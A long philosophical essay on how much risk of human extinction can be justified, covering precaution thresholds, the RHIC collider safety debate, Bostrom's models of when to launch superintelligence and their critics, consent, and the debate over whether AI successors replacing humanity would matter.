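Absolute priority avoids Gardiner's problem with Case B because it requires people to choose whichever option has the lower chance of extinction, but the lack of exceptions to this rule is itself a problem.

Suppose a government can pay for a programme that will save a million children from malaria. An adviser calculates that the programme will slightly increase international travel, which will raise the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone by one in a trillion. If survival has absolute priority, the government must let the children die.

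One chance in a trillion of killing eight billion people amounts to 0.008 expected deaths. Even if extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives, a hundredth of the number of children. But these sums are irrelevant under absolute priority, because the number of children matters only when the chances of extinction are exactly equal.

A government that considered other goods only when its options carried equal risks of extinction would almost never consider them. Building a school, changing a tax and opening a railway all affect who travels, what people invent and which governments stay in power, so each must change the chance of extinction by at least a tiny amount.

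Nobody could follow such a rule anyway, because nobody can measure differences of one in a trillion. The government would have to base every policy on guesses about remote effects, and a new guess could reverse its decision. For example, a different adviser might point out that one of the million children could grow up to prevent a pandemic.

The natural reply is that wild guesses on each side cancel out. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes a similar point. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism for a disaster, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to. This is a good answer for someone who gives survival heavy weight, because she only needs the chances to be close. If she gives it absolute priority, they must be exactly equal, since the slightest reason to think one is larger decides what she should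 do.

The philosopher Martin Peterson has argued more generally that the precautionary principle, once made precise, becomes incoherent as a decision rule. Stewart (2025) takes up this argument in *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability*.

### Can a threshold help?

The obvious fix is to ignore very small risks. A government might give survival absolute priority only when a choice changes the chance of extinction by more than one in a million. It could then pay for the malaria programme without breaking its own rule.

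This version can produce circular preferences, so that whichever option people choose, the rule requires them to prefer another. Suppose the government has three economic plans. The Modest plan adds no risk, the Middling plan adds a risk of 0.6 in a million and makes everyone richer, and the Lavish plan adds a risk of 1.2 in a million and makes everyone richer still. Under the rule, the government should prefer Middling to Modest, and Lavish to Middling, because each difference in risk is too small to count. But Lavish is 1.2 in a million riskier than Modest, which is over the threshold, so the government should also prefer Modest to Lavish.

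The government could avoid the circle by treating any total risk below one in a million as zero. But if humanity already faces a 1% risk from other sources, every option's total risk is far above that threshold, and a difference of one in a trillion between options again decides which one the government chooses.

A risk threshold for each project, by contrast, lets small risks add up. If 10,000 projects a year each carry a one-in-a-million risk of ending humanity, the total risk is about 1% a year. Over a century, the chance that one of them ends humanity is 63%. A company could also get a dangerous project approved by dividing it into ten smaller ones.

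To prevent this, governments could set a limit on the total risk and divide it among projects. They would then have to decide whether a cancer laboratory deserves a larger share than a space telescope, and whether any project is valuable enough to justify raising the limit. In making those decisions, they would be comparing the value of survival with that of other goods, so they would be giving survival heavy weight but no longer absolute priority.

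During the Second World War, some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes a 1959 interview in which Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. The physicist Hans Bethe later suggested that Compton made up the figure "off the top of his head". The study of the danger had given convincing reasons why the atmosphere wouldn't burn, but no probability.

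### The collider scare

A similar fear arose in 1999 about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State that smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. After *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether the machine could make black holes, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it couldn't, but he mentioned another possible disaster involving hypothetical particles called strangelets. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), he called this disaster "not plausible", but journalists were soon asking Brookhaven whether the lab was about to destroy the Earth.

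The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to investigate. They published their findings as Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They considered three disasters:

- A black hole might form and swallow the Earth. They found that the effects of gravity in the collisions would be absurdly small.
- The collisions might knock empty space into a more stable state, and the change would spread through the universe at the speed of light. But cosmic rays have already caused about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions, against some 2 × 10¹¹ planned at RHIC, which puts the chance below 2 in 10³⁶.
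- A strangelet might turn every nucleus it touched into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the lumps would need a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The panel thought each of these unlikely.

The panel also had evidence from the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it from cosmic rays. Over five billion years, these rays have caused around 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface without destroying it. Jaffe and colleagues saw no reason to delay the experiments, and RHIC started operating in 2000.

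The Moon's survival doesn't fully prove that colliders are safe, because a strangelet made there by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it would probably break up before doing any harm, while one made in a collider might be almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in space. Some of these would produce slow strangelets, which would drift into gas clouds, end up inside new stars and make them explode. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, dangerous strangelets must be extremely rare. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

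### 120 expected deaths

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought these papers showed much less than their authors claimed. The main result from Dar and colleagues was that the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million. Kent multiplied this by the world's population at the time:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 deaths

He argued that nobody would have allowed the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people, for instance by leaking radiation. If most people are at least as averse to a small chance of killing everyone as to the certainty of killing the same expected number of people, this level of risk was also unacceptable. The claim about 500 million years was wrong, because an upper limit of 2 in a billion a year, added up over that time, doesn't rule out the likely destruction of the Earth.

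The Brookhaven panel's most cautious limit was weaker still. In the first version of its report, the panel found that under one set of assumptions the risk could be as high as about 1 in 10,000, or 600,000 expected deaths, and described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel withdrew the phrase and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. It also improved its calculation, which lowered the limit to about 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths.

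These figures are upper limits on the risk, based on the Moon's survival. The true risk could be zero, and Kent thought it was zero if current physics is correct. Jaffe and colleagues could fairly reply that their main case rested on physics and not on the Moon, and Kent accepted that this might be defensible. He complained that scientists had told the public that the limits alone were reassuring, and that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. When Kent raised the point about expected deaths, Alvaro De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population.

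It isn't absurd, but it seems so because people are used to ignoring risks this small to themselves. A risk of 2 in 100 million is about the same as an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But the collider would have imposed that risk on six billion people at once, almost none of whom had any say.

### What risk would be acceptable?

Kent tried to use rules that governments already accept to set a limit on the risk of human extinction. British guidelines for nuclear waste aimed to keep the chance of serious harm to a small group, perhaps five people, below one in a million a year. Applying the same standard to the whole world gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. If humanity could otherwise expect to last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time, extinction would also prevent 10¹⁷ future lives, and counting them lowers the limit by a factor of ten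 million, to about 1 in 10²² a year.

The most persuasive objection Kent considered is that he left out the benefits. Discoveries in basic physics might one day save many lives, and the chance of this is probably much greater than 1 in 10¹⁵. Kent accepted that this could justify a less strict limit. But the public had heard that the risk was negligible, and a benefit can only show that a risk is worth taking.

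Some people involved in the decision preferred an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely to cause extinction than an asteroid, a risk of about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year wouldn't be excused by the fact that everyone eventually dies of natural causes. The test also wrongly assumes that people can do nothing about asteroids.

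Gardiner's principle doesn't settle the matter either. People could do without the collider's results, the possible loss was total, and the odds were uncertain, so the principle applies if the strangelet disaster was realistic. Most physicists thought it wasn't, but deciding how unlikely a disaster must be before it stops being realistic raises Kent's question again.

There is also the chance that the safety argument itself contains a mistake. Ord and colleagues point out that a report can only give the probability of disaster *if its reasoning is sound*. Write *X* for the disaster and *A* for the argument's being sound. Then

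P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is wrong, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is wrong, the real risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives it a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error.

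Such errors do happen. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The RHIC argument also had a gap. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005 that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion a year, but RHIC had been running for five years by then.

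Physicists at CERN later made a stronger case for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They gave three arguments against a black-hole disaster: any black holes would evaporate; any that didn't would keep an electric charge, and their effects would already have been seen in nature; and any remaining kind would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. One of these physicists spoke of odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰. But as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) observes, the upper limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed, which nobody can put anywhere near 10⁻⁴⁰.

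The weak point in this reasoning is the estimate of how likely disaster is if the safety argument fails. A mistake in a proof that a machine is safe doesn't make the machine dangerous, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what probability to use. Someone who thinks strangelets are fantasy can choose one so small that the risk becomes negligible. Ord and colleagues reply that she should give a reason for her choice when the stakes are this high.

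Kent wanted governments to agree on acceptable limits of risk beforehand, after a debate that included experts with no stake in the project. He didn't conclude that laboratories must refuse every experiment of this kind. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, likewise treat precaution as a matter for societies to decide politically. The RHIC experiment could have been run a few years later, and Kent thought that more theoretical work, and perhaps some smaller experiments first, could almost certainly have lowered the upper bounds on its risk a great deal.

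## How much risk of extinction could the benefits of AI justify?

Delaying the Brookhaven collider by a few years would have deprived physicists of some results and affected almost no one else. Delaying a technology that could cure diseases is different, because people die while they wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this point to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. About 170,000 people die every day. He thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure all diseases and restore the old to youthful health.

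Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", though more slowly. He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because anyone who declines to play roulette is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation may kill her, but she will die without it, and if it succeeds she will gain many healthy years.

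Bostrom judges the operation only by how it would affect people who are already alive. This is the paper's most important assumption. He leaves for future work what he calls the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist. In *Astronomical Waste* he took that perspective and concluded that a small cut in risk was worth a very long delay, and he hasn't withdrawn that conclusion. The new paper answers a narrower question, so it can't show that an early launch would be best all things considered.

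### Why the limit is 97%

Suppose people can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The 40 years are roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). To get 1,400, Bostrom supposes that medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying at about 0.07% a year, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

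The limit stays high even if the benefits are much smaller. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, launching it would still raise life expectancy at any risk below one third (1 − 40/60). If those 60 years were twice as good as life is now, the limit would be two thirds.

But an average doesn't show how likely the worst outcome is. Launching gives people an expected 56 years, which is more than 40, even when there is a 96% chance that everyone dies immediately.

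### When does waiting stop being worthwhile?

People could delay launching a superintelligence while researchers make it safer, instead of launching it today or giving it up altogether. Bostrom models this delay by assuming that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying at the usual rate.

In the model, 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting and miss the chance of a very long life. If a launch has a 20% chance of failing, those people would have had an 80% chance of that life without the wait. A year's wait therefore loses about 2% of what people stand to gain, and it is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points or more.

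Suppose safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 20%, a year's work lowers it to 18%, which barely justifies the delay, and the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. The starting risk changes how long people should wait, but in both cases they should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

That level depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If research halved the risk every year, people should wait until it was about 3%. If research cut the risk by only 1% a year, they should launch once it fell to about 69%, because most of them would be dead before further waiting achieved much. In this model, very slow safety research is a reason to launch sooner. Long waits make sense only if the risk starts very high and research is slow but not hopeless.

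The recommended waits are too short because the model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That rate does give people 40 more years on average, but most deaths come in old age. The 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population, so a year's delay means about a third as many deaths as the model assumes. With 0.8% in the same formula, the best wait when the risk starts at 20% rises from eight months to about 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6%. Eleven years is probably a little too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older, but the best wait is still years rather than months.

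### Discounting, better lives and fear of loss

Bostrom then changes what people care about, first by supposing that they discount the future, so that each year of life counts 3% less than the year before. Centuries of extra life then add little. The 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, compared with 18 for the ordinary 40 years, so the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%.

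He next supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which makes people more eager to launch, but only up to a point. If the risk is falling by a tenth each year, people should wait while it is above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards, because they should care most about living to see it.

Finally, he supposes that extra life has diminishing value, so that twice as much life is worth only about 1.7 times as much. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between doubling her remaining life and dying now, but would take the gamble if the chance of winning were above 60%.

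The table adds these assumptions one at a time. The first column of figures follows from Bostrom's formulas, and the waits come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking if people must launch now or never | Best wait if a 20% risk falls by 10% a year | Best wait if a 50% risk falls by 10% a year | Best wait if a 50% risk falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
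| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also, life is twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Also, extra life has diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest and that aversion to risk doesn't radically change his results. But he assumes mild aversion, based on studies of how people value longer lives. Someone who would need a 90% chance of success before staking her life on doubling it should accept a risk of at most about 18%, not 61%, if the other assumptions in the last row stay the same. Many people are probably at least that cautious.

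### Hurry, then pause

A constant rate of safety progress isn't very realistic either. Bostrom expects progress to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could test that system directly and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow again after they had solved the easiest problems.

In one of his eight scenarios, the system takes five years to build, while research lowers the risk by 5% a year. Once the system is built, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause between building the system and releasing it is 1.3 years, which ends just as the rapid progress does. The risk at launch would still be about 20%.

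If people could also shorten the first stage, they should build the system immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years, and then launch it. The risk would be about 26%, but they would have the benefits five years sooner. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends on the burst of progress, which is only an assumption. It also depends on people pausing once they have the system, when the temptation to release it will be greatest.

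Bostrom also considers safety tests. Repeated failures would be a reason to keep waiting, and repeated passes would be a reason to launch, so people should choose a policy that responds to test results instead of setting a launch date in advance. In the scenario above, if people start out with no idea how large the risk is, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the risk.

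Ordinary medical progress could justify much longer waits. In a scenario where the AI system already exists and the risk starts at 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years. If doctors had already found a way to keep death rates as low as superintelligence could, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 with a lower discount rate. Some readers complained that the paper treats this possibility as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a later launch better for people alive today.

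He also writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls the launch date, and a badly designed pause might push development into secret military programmes, become permanent, or require a worldwide system of control. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, although such leads are now only a few months long.

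### The old and the young

The best launch date for the average person may be a bad one for many people. If superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life, a woman who can expect another 60 years gains from a launch only if the risk of extinction is below 25%, since 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. A man of 80 who can expect another eight years gains at any risk up to 71%.

Many philosophers think we should give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. People in poor countries are younger on average, but they still have fewer years left than people in rich ones.

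Bostrom considers a version of the reply that the old have already had the good fortune of a long life. On this view, which he calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. This would favour the young and justify longer delays. He suspects that the view appeals to us only because old age now brings illness, loneliness and dependence, which superintelligence might end. He also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their last year they would trade for being in excellent health during the rest of it. Over two-thirds would trade a month or less.

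The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, and so that they still benefit from living longer. It doesn't settle whose claim is stronger. If a launch goes wrong, a ten-year-old girl loses perhaps 70 years and the 80-year-old patient loses a few. Someone who gives priority to whoever would end up with the shortest life should therefore worry more about the girl.

### What existing people want

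In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly to this paper, though he admires Bostrom's earlier work. He thinks most people want something very different from maximising their own years of good life. If an average person were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse she would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he doubts that she would say 95%, 20% or even 1%. He thinks she would be more likely to find the question crazy. He considers it paternalistic to tell her that she is confused about her own interests, and he doesn't favour paternalism that gives people long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

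A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar point, that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom accepted that people have such wishes, but replied that concern for children is a reason to launch later and concern for ageing parents a reason to launch earlier. He thought the wish for the world to go on belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

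That last reply is a large concession. The people who want the world to go on already exist, so a study of what is good for existing people can leave out their wish only if it assumes that they benefit from nothing but good experiences. If Scheffler is right that much of what we do depends on there being people after us, the wish may also be stronger than it looks.

Even modest concern for future generations makes a large difference to the result. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the basic model allows a wait of eight months. The wait grows to nearly 11 years if people now alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who might come later. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%.

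Another critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked humanity on any slim chance of immortality, and we might never have existed. Bostrom answered that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct, and that philosophers often work out what a position implies without endorsing it. He said the view might be one part of a more plausible one. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations.

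This is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, but it limits how anyone can use the results. Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving himself room to disown any reckless conclusion as merely what follows from the view he was examining. Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper loosely in favour of acceleration. His surgery analogy makes this more likely, because he presents it without saying that it leaves out everyone who isn't yet born.

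### Killing most people to save the rest

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that his "probability of doom" could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. In response, a reader imagined a superintelligence that would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. Everyone's life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the usual 40. The calculation is the same as for a 97% risk of killing everyone, but hardly anyone would accept the lottery.

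For someone who cares at all about the future, the gamble on extinction is even worse than the lottery. About 240 million people could continue human history after the lottery, but nobody could after a failed launch. Parfit thought this difference was enormous, but the person-affecting model cannot account for it.

Bostrom replied that he meant to show only that a launch at a 97% risk would raise life expectancy on the stated assumptions, not that the risk was acceptable. He also thought that killing people at random might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the lottery would leave the survivors and victims very unequal.

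The first point is fair, and the paper's more complicated models give lower limits on acceptable risk. The distinction between killing people and letting them die helps whoever launches the system less, because she is the one doing something dangerous.

The gains might also be unequal. Bostrom assumes in his models that everyone gets the same long life after a successful launch. Suppose instead that only one person in ten could get the treatment. Average life expectancy after success would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, so a launch would raise the average if the risk of extinction were below 77%. But nine people in ten would face that risk and gain nothing from the launch.

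### Who may consent for everyone?

A heart patient can decide for herself whether to risk an operation, but someone who launches a superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including those who would have refused. Häggström is shocked that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, which he thinks is probably asking too much. But he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches one.

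Bostrom has said that his analysis is separate from the question of who should decide. Similarly, a doctor can explain the odds of an operation without claiming the right to perform it. This separation seems right, but it means that nobody has permission to launch an AI system just because the expected benefits outweigh the risks.

It isn't obvious that a majority could give permission either. Suppose 60% of people voted to accept a 20% risk of extinction. The other 40%, about 3.2 billion people, would face a 20% chance of death that they had voted against, which amounts to 640 million expected deaths among them. Majorities do impose risks on minorities, such as by raising a speed limit, but those risks are tiny by comparison, and nearly all the losing voters survive and can campaign for a lower limit. Russell's objection to people who would impose a nuclear war on everyone else applies here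 too. Children, who have the most years to lose, can't consent at all.

Defenders of a launch can answer that delay also harms people without their consent. A woman who dies of cancer during a ten-year pause didn't agree to it. Her complaint is serious, and becomes more so as the risk of launching gets smaller. But she would be asking others to risk their lives so that she might live. Similarly, a patient with failing kidneys has a strong claim on doctors and public money, but she can't force a stranger to undergo dangerous surgery.

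Small risks can't all require consent, or nobody could fly an aeroplane over a town. A sensible rule would require wider agreement as the risk grows. An open decision by accountable governments might be enough for a risk of one in a billion, but even a large majority seems too little for a risk of 20%.

### Growth against extinction

Superintelligence might make people richer as well as healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs the extra wealth against the risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, Jones imagines a utilitarian planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best time to stop depends very heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

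Suppose, for example, that the AI raises consumption by 10% a year while it runs, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and that people now value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Running the AI for another year brings a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption in every later year. It also brings a 1% chance of losing all those years, which is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption for each of them. The gain is larger, so the planner should carry on. The planner should stop only when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

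People reach that point as they get richer and care more about safety than consumption, as in Aschenbrenner's model. How soon they reach it depends on the curvature of utility, which is how steeply the value of extra consumption falls:

| | Each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last | Each doubling is worth half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| Best time to run the AI | 40 years | 4.5 years |
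| Consumption at the end | 55 times as high | 1.6 times as high |
| Chance that everyone has died | 33% | 4% |

Both columns assume the same AI and the same present value of life. A moderate disagreement about the value of money changes the tolerable risk from 4% to 33%. In the second column, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth more valuable, so nobody should accept a one-time risk above about 14% to get it.

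Bostrom reports that the planner in Jones's model tolerates a much greater total risk if the AI also reduces deaths from other causes. This is because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Someone who has almost no use for more money may still want another 40 years. If the AI doubled people's remaining lives from 40 years to 80, they could accept a risk of up to 50% for that benefit alone, or about 23% if they discounted the future at 3% a year. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

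The planner in this example can only run the AI or stop. Bostrom cites a follow-up by Houlden (2024) that adds economic growth without AI, and safety progress from pausing or from spending on research. People lose less by stopping if they can get richer anyway, and they gain something by waiting if they can make the AI safer.

### Caution without the survival premise

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use for roads and medicines justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, even if it counts only living citizens. If they are right, people who don't care about future generations also have reason to spend much on safety, although Bostrom's model could suggest otherwise.

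American agencies value preventing one expected death at roughly $10 million. Suppose a programme would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point. In a country of 330 million people, it would prevent 330,000 expected deaths, which are worth $3.3 trillion at that rate. The programme would be well worth funding at $300 billion, even without counting benefits to people in the distant future or giving survival any special priority.

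Shulman and Thornley also think cost-benefit analysis is a better basis for public policy than an argument from the size of the future. That argument would require people now alive to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Under cost-benefit analysis, spending to reduce the risk would stop when the next dollar would save more lives elsewhere.

Their argument fits Bostrom's model better than it might seem. If success means 1,400 years of life, each percentage point of risk that researchers remove adds 14 years to every living person's life expectancy. Someone who accepts that should want to spend enormous sums on safety research, as long as the research doesn't delay the launch. She would agree with more cautious people about the spending but disagree with them about whether to wait.

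Cost-benefit analysis doesn't settle whether to launch, though. A government that counts the deaths a catastrophe would cause should also count the deaths a cure for ageing would prevent, and then it has to repeat Bostrom's calculation. The analysis is most useful for measures that lower the risk by spending money rather than by delaying the launch for years.

### One project, three verdicts

Suppose a company could launch a superintelligence now with a 20% chance of killing everyone, and each year of safety research would cut that risk by a tenth. If the launch succeeds, everyone alive can expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40.

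On the person-affecting view, the company in the basic model should wait about eight months. On the total view, a year's delay matters much less. If humanity would otherwise last a million years and faced no other dangers, waiting would be worthwhile as long as each year's research cut the risk by more than one in a million. At this rate of progress, the wait would last about 94 years. If other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and a successful launch would end them, the best wait would fall to about 29 years.

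If the choice were between launching now and never launching, someone who holds the total view would also have to ask how much better superintelligence would make the whole future. If there were no other dangers, an 80% chance of success would be worth taking only if success would make the future at least 25% better. All these calculations are irrelevant under a prohibition on gambling, such as the one Jonas proposed.

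| View | Launch now or never? | Launch later, if research keeps lowering the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting view | Launch, since the risk is below 97% | After about 8 months, at a risk of about 19% |
| Total view | Launch only if it would make the whole future at least 25% better | After about 94 years, at a risk of about 1 in 100,000, or after about 29 years, at a risk of about 1%, if other dangers are serious |
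| Prohibition on gambling | Never launch | Not while any real risk of extinction remains |

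## Would it matter if AI systems took humanity's place?

On the total view, the case for delaying superintelligence assumes that the future is worth nothing if a launch kills everyone. But the AI system would still exist, and it might build a civilisation. If the machines in it led good lives, much of what people value about humanity might continue without humans. Whether this would make up for the loss depends on what the survival premise is meant to protect, which could be our species itself or something humans have, such as reason, happiness or culture.

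Some people hold the successor view, that it would be no loss, or even a gain, if worthy artificial minds replaced humanity. They sometimes accuse those who disagree of prejudice.

### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused his friend Elon Musk of speciesism. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, as summarised in Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, places the quarrel at Musk's 2013 birthday party, where Musk argued that without safeguards, AI systems might replace humans entirely. The New York Times places it at his 2015 birthday party, according to IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist' Who Prefers Humans*. In that account, Page called Musk a "specieist" in front of other guests and accused him of preferring humans to future digital life forms.

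In Musk's own account, quoted by Fortune (2023), Page called him a speciesist "for being pro-human" and Musk replied, "Well, what team are you on Larry?" Musk says their conversations led to the creation of OpenAI. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk was still repeating the accusation against Page in April 2026.

The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word "speciesism" in defending animals. *Science and Speciesism* quotes his definition of it as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species and against others. Critics of speciesism think comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whichever species has them, so if a pig and a child feel the same pain, they consider the pig's pain just as bad. The same reasoning would apply to machines if they can feel pain.

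Wanting to stop machines from killing people isn't speciesism in this sense. People have a strong interest in staying alive, and someone can protect that interest without giving it extra weight for being human. But suppose everyone now alive has died of old age, and either humans or equally happy machines will live on Earth from then on. Someone who prefers the humans merely because they are human seems to be a speciesist by Singer's definition.

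### Williams's defence

Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, defends giving preference to humans. He argues that the universe has no point of view, so nothing can be important or unimportant from its point of view. People who put humans first can say that humans matter more *to us* without claiming that humans matter more in some absolute sense.

Singer would ask for a reason to favour humans. Williams answers that "it's a human being" already works as one. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without first asking how intelligent the victims are. Williams thinks racism works differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they rarely relied on race alone and instead made false claims about intelligence or character. People who favour humans don't usually look for a further justification.

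He doubts that they would find one. They could point to language and culture, but they would then have to show that the flourishing of culture is simply better than the flourishing of insects, whose diversity is also spectacular. Singer's criteria for when killing is especially serious include self-awareness, rationality and autonomy, all of which a machine could have. But Williams asks why those properties should matter morally if being human doesn't. One possible answer is that we value them, but we also value being human.

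This argument works better for rationality than for pain. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who holds that we have reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, whether or not we care about it. Savulescu seems right about pain, since we would have reason to help a machine in agony even if nobody felt any loyalty to it. But how we should treat existing machines has little bearing on whether they should replace us.

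### The benevolent aliens

Williams tests loyalty to humanity with a story about intelligent, kind aliens who have much more experience than we do of running peaceful societies. They want to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. In a harsher version, they study our history fairly and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Williams thinks someone who has given up the human prejudice may have no grounds for resisting, because any reluctance could be one more self-serving bias. The only question left is "Which side are you on?", and Musk says he asked Page nearly the same thing.

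Grau quotes Singer's answer: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would recommend removing humanity. But if removal were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should reject the instinct to defend our species. Savulescu suggests that self-interest could justify resistance even if morality didn't. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams asked whether someone without the human prejudice could resist on moral grounds.

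If the aliens meant to kill us, each of the eight billion people who want to live could object without mentioning her species. The story tests loyalty to humanity better if the aliens settle on Earth only after the last humans have freely chosen to have no children and died in old age. Nobody has murdered anyone in this version, but a person with Williams's loyalties would still think something terrible had happened.

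Williams's defence of loyalty to our species gives human survival heavy weight but not absolute priority. A father may rescue his daughter from a fire before a stranger's child, but he may not push the stranger's child into the fire to save her. Williams accepts that group loyalty has often gone with lies and violence, and he thinks concern for other creatures is part of a humane outlook. His defence therefore lets people refuse to build their own replacements, but it wouldn't let them torture conscious machines to make human survival slightly more likely.

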